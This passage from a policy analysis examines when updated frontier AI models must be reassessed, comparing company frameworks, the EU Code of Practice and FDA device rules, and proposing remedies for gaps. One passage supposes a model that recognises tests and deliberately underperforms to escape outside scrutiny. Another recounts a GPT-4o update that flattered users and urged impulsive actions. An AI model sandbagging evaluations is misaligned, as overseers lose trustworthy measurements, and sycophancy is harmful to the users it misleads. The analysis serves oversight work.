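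Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

An auditor checking whether a company followed its own framework could examine a decision that an update was minor, but how much the audit could establish would depend on how the company wrote its test. At Meta, the auditor could compare the compute total for the last reported version with the total for each later release and ask why a rise of 70%, for example, did not lead to a report. The auditor could also list every new tool and ask for the test results that showed no material gain. With a framework like xAI's, the auditor could confirm that the yearly assessment took place. If nobody had run the optional checks on an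 updated model, the auditor could record this but could not call it a breach.

The auditor would also need to know about updates for which the company published nothing, because system cards list only the releases that the company considered important enough to document. To find the others, the auditor would have to work from deployment logs, which record each change to the deployed model, and then look for a dated decision about each one. If the company kept no record of these decisions, the auditor could find that the process was missing but would struggle to show that a particular update should have led to a report.

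## Testing an update by comparison with an earlier model

Most of the rules described so far depend on how much compute the developer used, how many months have passed, or which tools it added. A developer can also run quick tests on the updated model, compare the scores with those of a model it has already assessed, and do a full assessment only if the difference matters. Anthropic's former "notably more capable" test worked partly in this way. The EU's Code of Practice contains a more detailed version in Appendix 2 of its safety chapter.

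*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) reduces a signatory's duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". In *The EU Code of Practice* (2025), Campos, who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, explains the purpose using Anthropic's three sizes of model, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If a company trains all three at once, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the smaller two, it can put most of its effort into Opus. A developer can use the same shortcut for an update by comparing it with the version it replaces.

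The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, which is the relevant one here. Meta is not on the list.

### What can serve as a reference

The Code applies both labels one risk at a time, so an update can be similarly safe for biological weapons but not for hacking. A model can be a safe reference for a given risk if it meets three requirements:

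- It was on the market before the Code came out on 10 July 2025, or it has been through a full assessment, the company judged its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has its Model Report.
- The signatory knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies, affordances and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models, and for any other model if the company has everything a full assessment would need, including the weights.
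- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4 were both on sale by the date in the first requirement, so either could be a reference without a full assessment under the Code. This concession matters less as time passes, because few new flagship versions would score below a model from mid-2025.

The second requirement lets a company use someone else's model as the reference, which could help a downstream modifier that has become a provider. But downloading the weights may not be enough, because a full assessment can also require details of the training data.

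### The three conditions for the update

First, the signatory must follow the Code's process for identifying risks and find no materially different scenario in which the update could cause the harm. Suppose an update lets a text model hold phone conversations in a cloned voice. Impersonating officials to thousands of voters becomes a new scenario for harmful manipulation, so the update fails for that risk whatever its test scores.

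The second condition is that the update scores no higher than the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error", on all the light benchmarks the signatory runs. These benchmarks must be relevant to the risk and at least state of the art. The signatory may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.

Third, there must be no known difference between the two models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. The Code's examples include differences in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, affordances and safeguards. Connecting a model to a command line may not change its scores on a written exam about hacking, but the new affordance would probably violate this condition. The word "known" weakens the condition, because a developer that looks less hard will know of fewer differences.

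The benchmarks are light, but unlike a company's routine checks at trigger points, they must meet the Code's full standard for rigour. A company therefore can't simply reuse scores from an overnight automated check.

### What the company no longer has to do

A signatory whose update qualifies for a given risk gets four exemptions. The first two apply to that risk alone.

- It doesn't have to bring in independent external evaluators (Appendix 3.5).
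- After release, it doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model, to its written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards (Measure 3.5).
- It doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report (Measure 10.2).
- It can skip the six-monthly report to the AI Office, if the update qualifies for every risk the company has identified.

All four reduce scrutiny from outside the company. The first is probably the most important. In the last round of drafting, the think tank interface asked for outside assessment unless a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The final Code has much the same exception and adds a second for similarly safe models.

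The Code is less clear about what the company can leave out of its own work. The *Safety & Security Chapter* never expressly waives internal evaluations, but Appendix 2 refers to "exemptions and/or reductions" in general terms. The chapter also requires the company to justify in its Model Report how the update and its reference meet each criterion, and why no outside evaluator took part. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for developers, is lenient on this point. Its imaginary developer runs lighter evaluations to confirm that the model stays within established bounds, and simplifies its reporting. METR warns that the template may not fully follow the Code.

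### Can an accepted update become the next reference?

The choice of earlier model determines whether the comparison shows small gains that have built up over several updates. If a fully assessed model scores 62% on a benchmark and its next three versions score 64%, 66% and 68%, the last is six percentage points above the assessed model but only two above its predecessor.

The Code doesn't specify which of the two must be the reference, but its text suggests the assessed model. Apart from models released before July 2025, a reference must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". Under the last paragraph of Appendix 2, if a reference loses its status, the company has six months to find another or to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of that process for the model that relied on it. If parts of the process are still outstanding for a similarly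 safe model, it hasn't completed the process and can't be a reference. The glossary also names the two kinds of model separately.

A company could argue instead that it has completed the process even if it used an exemption, because the Code requires a full assessment before every first release and includes the exemption for external evaluators in its rules for evaluations. The argument is not absurd, but it makes the last paragraph hard to explain, because there would be nothing left to complete. The Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs so that companies apply the Code consistently, could settle the question. Until then, a company can avoid it by hiring outside evaluators and doing the skipped work, which would make the update a reference on either reading.

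For comparisons, the glossary defines "model" as a single version. A 2026 update to a model released in June 2025 therefore does not count as having been on the market before the Code, even though the Commission's lifecycle rule treats later versions as the same model.

### How much of a difference is chance

The second condition depends on comparing scores, and benchmark scores vary by luck. Take a benchmark of 200 questions on which the reference model scores 62%, and treat each answer as an independent draw with a 62% chance of being right. The standard error, a measure of how far a score typically strays from its true value, is:

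√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200) ≈ 3.4 points

The difference between two such scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or about 4.85 points. In 95% of cases, two independent runs of the same model will differ by less than 1.96 × 4.85 ≈ 9.5 points.

An update's score of 68% could therefore be due to chance. The update may still be better than the earlier model. If its true ability were six points higher, a test of this size would show a statistically significant gain only about a quarter of the time.

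The table shows how the range shrinks with more questions, still starting from 62%. The last column gives the chance that a real three-point gain would show up as significant.

| Questions | Difference that chance alone can produce (95%) | Chance of detecting a real 3-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19 points | 5% |
| 200 | 9.5 points | 9% |
| 500 | 6 points | 16% |
| 2,000 | 3 points | 50% |
| 4,000 | 2.1 points | 79% |

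A developer needs about 2,000 questions to distinguish a difference of three percentage points between two models from chance, and even then would miss a real gain of that size half the time. Many dangerous capability evaluations are far smaller. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 hacking challenges and Claude Opus 4 solved 16. On a set that small, chance alone can produce a difference of about eight challenges, so Opus 4.1 would have had to solve about 24 for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

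Developers can detect smaller differences with a small benchmark by giving both models the same questions and looking only at those that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If there are 40 such questions out of 200, the difference that chance could plausibly produce falls from 9.5 points to about 6.2. Repeated attempts at each question also help, but a benchmark of 35 challenges remains imprecise with either method.

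Noise can also make a harmless update fail. Suppose a developer runs ten independent benchmarks on an update that is exactly as capable as its reference, and treats any significant rise as a failure. Each benchmark has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant rise by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%. If any rise counted as a failure, however small, almost every such update would fail, because each score is as likely to land above the reference as below it.

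The wording permits two readings. The better reading is that the margin of error itself must be negligible, which rules out a benchmark with a margin of 9.5 points. The glossary supports this reading by listing large enough samples and measuring statistical power among the signs of a valid evaluation. The other reading, that any difference within the range of chance is negligible, would reward bad tests, since a developer with a 50-question benchmark could dismiss a gain of 18 points.

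### When equal scores are misleading

More questions reduce noise, but they don't help if the scores are wrong in a consistent direction.

One cause is saturation. Once the reference model has reached the maximum score on a benchmark, no later version can score higher, so every update meets the second condition on that benchmark. This is already a problem with Anthropic's formal tests. The AI Office could object that a saturated benchmark is no longer state of the art. The developer would then need a harder benchmark and would have to run it on both models.

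Even if scores on a benchmark can still rise, the benchmark may measure the wrong thing. METR notes in its template that benchmark scores do not map clearly to the capacity for real-world harm.

A second cause is a difference in elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do through better prompts, tools and extra computing. For example, a team might spend a month on elicitation for the reference model, raising its score from 50% to 62%, then quickly test the update with standard prompts and get 58%. The update looks four points worse, but it is eight points better when both models are tested with standard prompts. Elicitation can change scores substantially, as Claude Fable 5's results at different effort settings showed.

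The Code's standards address this fairly well on paper. They require state-of-the-art elicitation, including further fine-tuning and adjustments to computing, software and tools. The developer must at least match the skill of the attackers it has in mind. This makes the "light" comparison much more work, and a company in a hurry could save time by doing less elicitation.

Comparison is hardest when a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms. In August 2025 Campos warned that models' awareness of their situation could "drastically undermine the value of evaluations" in the coming years. Suppose an updated model can solve 75% of the questions but deliberately fails one in six of those. It scores 62.5%, almost level with the reference model, and a benchmark of 20,000 questions would produce the same score with a smaller margin of error.

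The Code requires developers to minimise the risk of such deception. To look for it, evaluators would want to read the model's reasoning and test a version without safeguards. Outside evaluators lose this access once an update counts as similarly safe, though the company's own team would keep it. A misleading score could therefore help exempt the update from testing by the people most likely to notice that the score was misleading.

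### The safety margin

To address these problems, the Code requires signatories to account for measurement error and missing information "by incorporating a sufficiently wide safety margin", but it gives no figure for that margin.

A strict developer could require the update's score, plus an allowance for chance, to stay at or below the reference score. Since only gains matter here, the allowance on 200 questions is 1.645 × 4.85 ≈ 8 points, so the update would have to score 54% or less. On 2,000 questions, the limit would be about 59.5%. A small, cheap model would easily pass when compared with a flagship, which is the case Campos described. Most upgrades would fail, since developers usually release them because they are better.

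A more lenient developer might decide in advance that a three-point gain is too small to matter, and then show that the true gain is smaller than that. If the two models score the same, this takes about 1,400 questions. The approach is reasonable, and if the benchmark is too small to rule out a three-point gain, the burden falls on the developer instead of the public. But somebody has to justify the three-point threshold, and nobody has established how benchmark points relate to risk.

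A margin works best against noise, because a developer can calculate how large the noise is. The developer can't calculate the effect of poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance that it hasn't noticed. A 20-point jump on a light benchmark is therefore a strong reason to run the full assessment, but equal scores are a much weaker reason to skip it. Appendix 2 relies on light benchmarks to justify skipping the assessment. Its other two conditions help, but both depend on the developer's judgement.

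### Measuring whether an update is a new model

A developer or regulator could also use a comparison to decide whether a modified model counts as a new model. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes basing that decision partly on how much the model's behaviour has changed. It considers two direct measures of that change and several substitutes that take fewer resources.

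Their preferred measure compares capability profiles. A profile gives a model's level in four broad areas, which *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* lists as attention and scanning; comprehension and composition; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. The distance between two profiles is the sum of the absolute differences:

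d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|

Suppose one update raises comprehension by 0.4 and the next raises quantitative reasoning by 0.4, and the threshold for a new model is 0.5. Neither update crosses the threshold alone, but the sum of the differences from the original model is 0.8 after both. If the measure were the largest single difference, it would still be 0.4. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because it adds up over successive changes, but this helps only if the regulator keeps comparing with the original model.

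The other direct measure looks at individual answers. Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA) measures how often two models choose the same option on multiple-choice questions, beyond what chance would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that both score 62% on questions with four options would agree on about 43% of the questions if they were unrelated, because 0.62² + 0.38²/3 ≈ 0.43. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.43) / 0.57 ≈ 0.65, where 1 would mean identical answers. The behaviour has clearly shifted even though the scores are the same. Conversely, CAPA may show only a small change when a model gives the same answers up to a certain difficulty and then improves sharply at the next level.

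The substitutes are the cost of the modification, the compute and data the developer used, and the number of parameters changed. They describe the modification rather than its result. They are easier to collect, but Pacchiardi and colleagues found no basis for using them without experiments linking each one to changes in behaviour. The link also depends on whether the modification adds or removes a skill, because adding one is much harder.

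Other researchers had already tried CAPA on pairs of models. This study proposes a protocol for testing modified models but does not run the experiments. Under the protocol, a regulator would, for example, store the weights of GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B with 8, 6 and 4 bits per number and measure how much each model's profile changed. The study does not set a threshold, which it treats as a policy choice.

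The preferred measure, capability profiles, fits the legal question better than the safety question. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that these profiles detect broad changes and may miss a model that has improved at only a few specific tasks. An improvement in hacking or virology after a short round of fine-tuning would be that kind of change. Comparing individual answers on benchmarks for one domain could catch it, but the result would depend heavily on which benchmarks the regulator picks.

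The European Commission (2025) reports that the collection that includes this study informed its guidelines. But the guidelines set no behavioural threshold, and instead use the lifecycle rule for providers and a compute ratio for modifiers. Even a behavioural test would have covered only changes to the model itself, since Pacchiardi and colleagues class prompting, tools and sampling methods as changes to the system. Under such a test, a developer that only added a tool would not have modified the model.

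## How an update can avoid reassessment, and proposed remedies

Every retesting rule has gaps, because it covers only some changes and uses an earlier version of the model as the baseline for comparison. A company would have to search for a few of these gaps, but most arise in the ordinary course of improving a model.

### Many small updates

Suppose a developer releases ten updates, each with 1.3 times the effective compute of the version before it. The tenth has about 13.8 times (1.3^10) the effective compute of the original model. A 4x trigger that compares each update with its predecessor never applies, because each increase is only 1.3x. If the trigger instead compares each update with the last fully assessed model, it applies at the sixth update.

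| Update | Ratio to its predecessor | Ratio to the last fully assessed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 4.8 (full assessment, which resets the baseline) |
| 7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.9 |

The fixed baseline requires one full assessment in ten updates, and the model never moves more than 3.7x beyond its last assessment without a new one.

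Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had this kind of baseline, as Meta's compute criterion does now. The EU's Code of Practice also counts small changes cumulatively since the last Model Report. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy doesn't count them this way, so a series of point releases, each with its own system card, could add up to a large increase in capability without any of them counting as "significantly more capable", and only the regular Risk Reports limit this drift.

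The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced the same problem with medical devices. Before selling many kinds of device, a manufacturer sends the FDA a notification called a 510(k), and the agency clears the device if it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. If the manufacturer later changes the device, federal regulations require a new 510(k) when the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change in its intended use.

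The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) tells manufacturers to compare each changed device with the one in their most recently cleared 510(k). They can make any number of small changes without a new submission until the cumulative effect crosses the threshold for one. Suppose the FDA cleared a pump whose alarm sounds within five seconds of a fault, and four software changes each add a second. The manufacturer has to assess the fourth change as an increase from five seconds to nine.

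Two other features of the FDA's approach would be useful for AI models. First, when a manufacturer submits a new 510(k), it should also describe earlier changes that didn't need one, if they are of a kind that the original submission would have covered, so the agency eventually learns about small changes. Second, a manufacturer must submit if its own analysis finds that a change could significantly affect safety, even if all its routine tests go well. The Code of Practice's "reasonable grounds" standard is easier on a company that hasn't tested an update.

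Under the FDA's standard, a manufacturer that intends a change to improve a device significantly will probably need a new 510(k) for that reason alone. AI developers release most model upgrades because they are better, so a literal copy of the rule would cover nearly all of them.

### Inputs that a compute count leaves out

A developer can also make a model more capable while using little compute that counts toward a threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) analyzes four ways to do this: fine-tuning, reusing an earlier model, expanding an earlier model, and using more compute on each answer. The paper describes the law as of December 2024, including a US executive order that set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the paper's arithmetic still applies to the thresholds in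 the EU and California.

**Model reuse.** Distillation is the best-known form. In kickstarting, a related technique, trained agents demonstrate a task to a new agent, which can end up outperforming them. Pistillo and Villalobos collect widely varying estimates of the compute saved. In one comparison, the best distilled language models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. In another, a kickstarted agent needed only about a tenth of the steps to match one trained from scratch. They settle on a saving of up to tenfold but acknowledge that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure it.

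They propose two remedies. A law could cover any model whose teacher was above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. Or it could lower the threshold for reused models by the expected saving, which would bring the EU's 10^25 FLOP down to 10^24. The distilled model in the earlier example has 6 × 10^24 FLOP of counted compute and a teacher trained with 5 × 10^25. It is below the EU threshold now, but either remedy would cover it. The first remedy would also cover a phone-sized model trained with 10^22 FLOP on the same teacher's outputs, but the second would not.

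The first remedy is easier to apply, because a regulator only has to know which model was the teacher. It would cover many weak models, but the burden need not be large if the developer can show that the small model is no more dangerous than a teacher it has already assessed, as the Code of Practice allows. The second remedy assumes a factor of ten, but the correct factor for a particular model could easily be three or thirty.

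In **model expansion**, the developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model. The enlarged model learns faster than a new one of the same size, saving an estimated 20% to 76% of training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos propose halving the compute threshold for such models, or cutting it to a fifth to be cautious. The EU's cumulative count probably includes compute from both the original training and the expansion, so it would miss only the compute saved.

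**Fine-tuning.** The paper recommends counting fine-tuning toward a threshold only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. The figure comes from a scaling law, an observed relationship between compute and a model's prediction error. The error has to fall by about 2% before the improvement is clearly more than noise, and under this scaling law error falls with compute raised to the power 0.15. The compute needed is therefore:

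0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%. The test applies to fine-tuning "in one instance or in the aggregate", so four rounds of 10% would count as 40%. The European Commission's one-third rule refers to the compute used for "the modification", so a company could try to argue that four rounds were four separate modifications.

Pistillo and Villalobos designed the 15% figure for the American order, but it would also narrow the gap in the EU's rule for modifiers. Under that rule, a modification that uses just under one third of the original model's training compute can take a model past 10^25 FLOP without anyone having to assess it. With a 15% threshold, this could happen only if the original was trained with between about 8.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, instead of between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

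The 15% figure marks the smallest detectable gain in general ability, so it has little bearing on a narrow skill such as writing cyberattacks, which a developer might teach with far less compute. The paper cites a training method that sharply improved models using 0.1% to 1% of their original compute. It leaves this gap because counting all fine-tuning would be unworkable. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 versions of Meta's Llama.

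Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, go further and would count only pre-training compute. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning typically adds around 1% more compute, and that nobody can re-measure a model every time someone fine-tunes it. The second reason is weaker now that reinforcement learning can take up a large share of training compute. Their main point has held up better, which is that compute should be a first filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny, with capability evaluations then helping to decide what the developer must do. On that view, a compute threshold can determine which developers a retesting rule covers, but something else should determine when they retest.

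According to Pistillo and Villalobos, spending 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, spending even more per answer can replace a larger increase. For example, if a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses 10^11 FLOP per request, then at 10^14 it would perform like a model trained with about 10^26, ten times the EU threshold. They propose converting the extra compute into its training equivalent and adding it to the model's training total.

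They doubt that many developers will take advantage of this, because it makes every request more expensive. That argument is good for products with millions of users but weak for attackers. If an ordinary request costs one cent, a thousandfold increase brings it to $10, which is trivial for someone who wants a single working exploit. The proposed conversion would also put the same weights above or below the threshold depending on a setting. Requiring developers to test at the highest setting they offer would be simpler. The Code of Practice already names an increase in inference compute as a possible reason to update a Model Report, so this gap is in the compute thresholds.

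### New tools and wider access

New tools and wider access use no training compute, so neither can trigger a FLOP threshold. The Code of Practice and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework cover both, at least when the change is significant, and Meta's framework mentions tools. Under California's SB 53, the developer decides whether a new tool is a "substantial modification", a term that hardly fits wider access.

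The FDA treats wider access as a change in its own right. A manufacturer that wants to sell a prescription device over the counter will probably need a new 510(k), even if the device is identical, because ordinary buyers need different instructions than doctors do. Moving from over-the-counter to prescription sale probably doesn't require one. An AI rule could likewise require a new risk analysis when a developer opens a restricted model to the public, but not when it restricts a public model.

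The developer wouldn't need to run the same tests in both cases. A command line changes what a model can do, so the developer has to measure its abilities again. Wider access doesn't change those abilities, so the developer would learn nothing by rerunning the biology evaluations, but it does need to review its safeguards. Suppose one user in 100,000 would attempt something seriously harmful, and the safeguards stop 99% of attempts. A million users would make about ten attempts, with about a 10% chance that at least one gets through. With 100 million users, there would be about 1,000 attempts and about ten would get through, so the developer may need stronger safeguards for the larger release.

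### Training that continues after the tests

A full assessment takes weeks, and a developer has little reason to stop training while its evaluators work. If the developer tests a checkpoint and continues reinforcement learning in the meantime, it will release a model that nobody has fully tested.

DeepSeek redid all of V4-Flash's post-training between the preview and the finished model. Dangerous-capability tests of the preview would therefore have covered different weights from the ones people were using in August. DeepSeek published both versions and explained the change, but when a company tests a private checkpoint, outsiders can learn how it differs from the released model only if the company tells them.

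Company triggers based on compute, such as Anthropic's 4x rule, can miss this training. SB 53 requires developers to summarize their assessments but does not specify how late in training they must carry them out. The Code is stricter, since further post-training that materially changes a model's capabilities is grounds for a new assessment.

Freezing the model during the tests would solve the problem but delay development by weeks. A faster method is to test the checkpoint in full, rerun the automated evaluations on the final weights, and reopen the assessment if the results differ. Under a similar FDA safeguard, a manufacturer that decides a change needs no new 510(k) must confirm this with its routine tests and reconsider if they produce anything unexpected. The developer could also record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights it tested, a short code that changes if any weight does.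 An auditor could then check whether the tested and released models are the same, though a fingerprint can't show how much a difference matters.

### Routine updates that change behaviour

An update can also make a model behave worse without making it more capable. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that one of them, on 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and acknowledged that such behaviour can raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

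This case shows that a developer can change how a model behaves for a very large number of people through an update that would not set off any capability trigger. The case involved flattery, so it is not evidence that a routine update has ever hidden a dangerous capability. But the same kind of change could affect safeguards. Suppose a model refuses 99% of requests for help with weapons, and an update meant to make it more agreeable lowers this to 95%. The model has gained no new knowledge, but five times as many dangerous requests now succeed.

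Rules based on gains in capability have this gap. The Code of Practice, published after the incident, also covers material changes in a model's tendencies, and harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that signatories must assess. A similar update today might therefore require a new assessment, but only if the company judged the change material.

Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI concluded it should test for behaviour problems as it would for any safety risk. This takes little effort, because a developer can automate most tests of refusals or flattery and run them on every release. It also helps to be able to withdraw an update. OpenAI could do this because it controlled the weights, but a developer cannot recall weights it has published.

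The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) treats software changes as design changes even if the manufacturer calls them a "hot fix", "patch" or "tweak". Exemptions depend on a change's effect. A change that only strengthens cybersecurity usually needs no new 510(k), and neither does one that only restores the device to its cleared specification. OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update would resemble the second kind, since it returned users to an earlier version.

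### Choosing the wording or the actor

Companies may also deliberately shape their conduct around a rule. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) use the word "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. They define it as conduct that complies with the letter of the EU AI Act, defeats the Act's purpose in some way, and saves the company money. In a historical case they cite, seed producers responded to new EU rules on genetically modified crops by using radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that were not legally "genetically modified".

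Their closest example to an update involves a company that uses a high-risk AI system and would take on a provider's duties if it substantially modified the system. The company might therefore avoid fine-tuning the model and instead steer it with carefully written prompts, which they call prompt-tuning. Even if the effect were the same, the company could argue that the change was too small to count. That argument looks weak on the wording of the Act, which defines a substantial modification by its effect on compliance or purpose and doesn't mention weights. But the company is the first to judge whether its change counts, and changing a prompt involves no training run that a regulator could find. The one-third rule for general-purpose models is easier to avoid this way because it measures only compute.

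Yew and colleagues also describe "benchmark shopping", in which a developer picks tests that make its model look unremarkable. This could undermine any rule that compares an update's scores with those of an earlier model, though the Code limits the practice by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks. A provider can also shift its duties to customers by defining its product's intended purpose so narrowly that a customer who uses it in any other way becomes the provider.

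These are mostly predictions based on precedents from other industries, and the paper acknowledges that there is little documentation of avoision under the Act so far. Smaller companies have a real motive, since compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, according to estimates the paper cites. For the developer of a frontier model, the delay probably matters more than the money.

Yew and colleagues recommend technical standards that fix the meaning of vague terms, and independent risk assessments instead of self-assessment. Standards would help most with words like "material", which companies can now interpret for themselves. Defining a change by its effect also helps, because a company then gains nothing by switching technique.

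### Several triggers at once

No single trigger covers all of these gaps, so an obvious remedy is to combine several and require action when any one applies. The triggers might be a fourfold rise in effective compute, six months since the last full assessment, a notable gain on dangerous capability tests, any new tool that lets the model act, and any wider release. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy combined two triggers, and the Code suggests a longer list. Similarly, a manufacturer that changes both the software and the labelling of a device applies the FDA's guidance for each, and will probably need a new 510(k) if either points to one.

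Using several triggers causes more false alarms. If each of five independent triggers applies to 10% of harmless updates, at least one will apply to about 41% of them (1 − 0.9^5). This is tolerable only if each trigger leads to tests that fit it. A new tool should lead to tests of hacking and autonomous action, and a wider release to a review of safeguards. A full assessment can follow if those results are worrying, or if the total change since the last full assessment is large.

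### Change plans approved in advance

For medical software that uses AI, the FDA lets manufacturers obtain approval for future updates along with the product. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan with three parts:

- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for developing and testing them, with pass marks set in advance;
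- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A manufacturer that departs from the plan, for instance by releasing a version that missed its pass mark, will generally be breaking the law, and the FDA can seek to seize the product or stop its sale. The FDA also wants the device's public summary to describe the plan. The current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts.

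The scheme also guards against drift from one product to the next. A manufacturer seeking clearance for a device by comparing it with an earlier one that has a plan must use the version the FDA cleared, without any changes made under the plan.

An AI developer could write a similar plan. Suppose its assessed model solves 12 of 40 hacking challenges. The plan might allow three rounds of reinforcement learning on coding over six months, provided that no version solves more than 16. If the versions solve 13, 15 and 17, the developer can release the first two but must fully assess the third, even though it solved only two more challenges than the second. The developer would need more than 40 challenges, because chance alone could produce differences of that size.

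This remedy handles small steps and fast release schedules better than any other. It would also give the developer certainty, which a word like "significantly" does not. But it doesn't fully suit general-purpose models. The manufacturer of software that detects skin cancer can state what an improvement would look like because the software does only one thing. A developer that continues reinforcement learning on a general-purpose model can't list in advance every ability that might appear, so the plan would have to include tests in areas where the developer expects no change.

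Someone also needs the power to reject the plan. The AI Act gives no regulator that power in advance over general-purpose models or most high-risk systems, and California has no dedicated regulator for its law.

### Published reasons and outside review

When a company decides not to retest an update, there is often no public record of the decision. The FDA requires manufacturers to document such decisions, and its investigators can demand to see the records. An AI rule could require a short note for each update, giving the baseline, the change, the checks the developer ran and why it stopped there. OpenAI published a very brief version of such a note when it gave its reason for reusing o3's system card for o3-pro, and even that gave readers something to dispute.

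Notes like these would take little work to write, and they would give Illinois's auditors something to check from 2028. They would also make it easier to notice when a company gives the same reason for ten updates in a row. Companies will object, fairly, that details of their training are secret, but they could publish the conclusion and the test results and show the rest to an auditor. The greater danger is that the notes become boilerplate. A rule can reduce this by requiring a score or a date wherever one exists.

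Outside review of the decision whether to retest takes much less work than outside testing of the model. If a developer released 50 updates a year and a reviewer spent one day on each note, the reviews would take 50 working days, fewer than the 64 that participants in two expert exercises may have spent on a single version of Anthropic's model. The reviewer needs the authority to order tests, or at least to report a disagreement in public. A yearly review would find a mistaken decision long after release, so the updates nearest to a dangerous threshold would need review before release.

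Finding enough reviewers may be difficult. Yew and colleagues note that the AI Act limits the role of independent assessors for now because they have little experience. Having reviewers read short notes is a more realistic start than having the same small group repeat every company's evaluations.

### The cost of testing everything

The main argument against closing every gap is that a rule triggered by every update would use up testing capacity on trivial ones. At the $5 million per full assessment assumed earlier, 50 updates would cost $250 million a year. The larger problem is specialists' time. If each assessment included two expert exercises totaling 64 working days, participants would spend 3,200 working days a year on them, mostly confirming that updates were minor. They could instead study the few updates that matter or develop better tests. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it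 lengthened its assessment interval from three months to six.

The FDA's history shows that such a rule can also fail politically. In 2011 the agency issued new guidance on when a changed device needed another 510(k) submission. The law firm Sidley (2017) recounts that manufacturers claimed submissions would grow exponentially, and that Congress took the extraordinary step of withdrawing the guidance in 2012. The National Law Review describes an "uproar" and an order to start over. The manufacturers had an interest in the outcome, and nobody could test their forecast because the guidance never took hold. The FDA needed five more years to issue a replacement, which it presented as no significant change of policy.

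The replacement combines a sensitive baseline with many exemptions, which seems right for AI models too. A developer could run automated tests on every update and reserve the full assessment for updates that fail those tests or differ greatly from the last assessed model.

Even this can trigger needless assessments. In the earlier example of ten benchmarks, each with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, about 22% of harmless updates failed at least one. Over 50 harmless updates, that is 11 needless full assessments, or $55 million. If the developer first repeats the failed benchmark with fresh questions, only about one in 40 of these false alarms would recur, leaving roughly one needless assessment every four years. But a real gain must then show up twice. A benchmark that detects a given improvement half the time would detect it in both tests only a quarter of the time, so the repeat should use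 many more questions than the first test.
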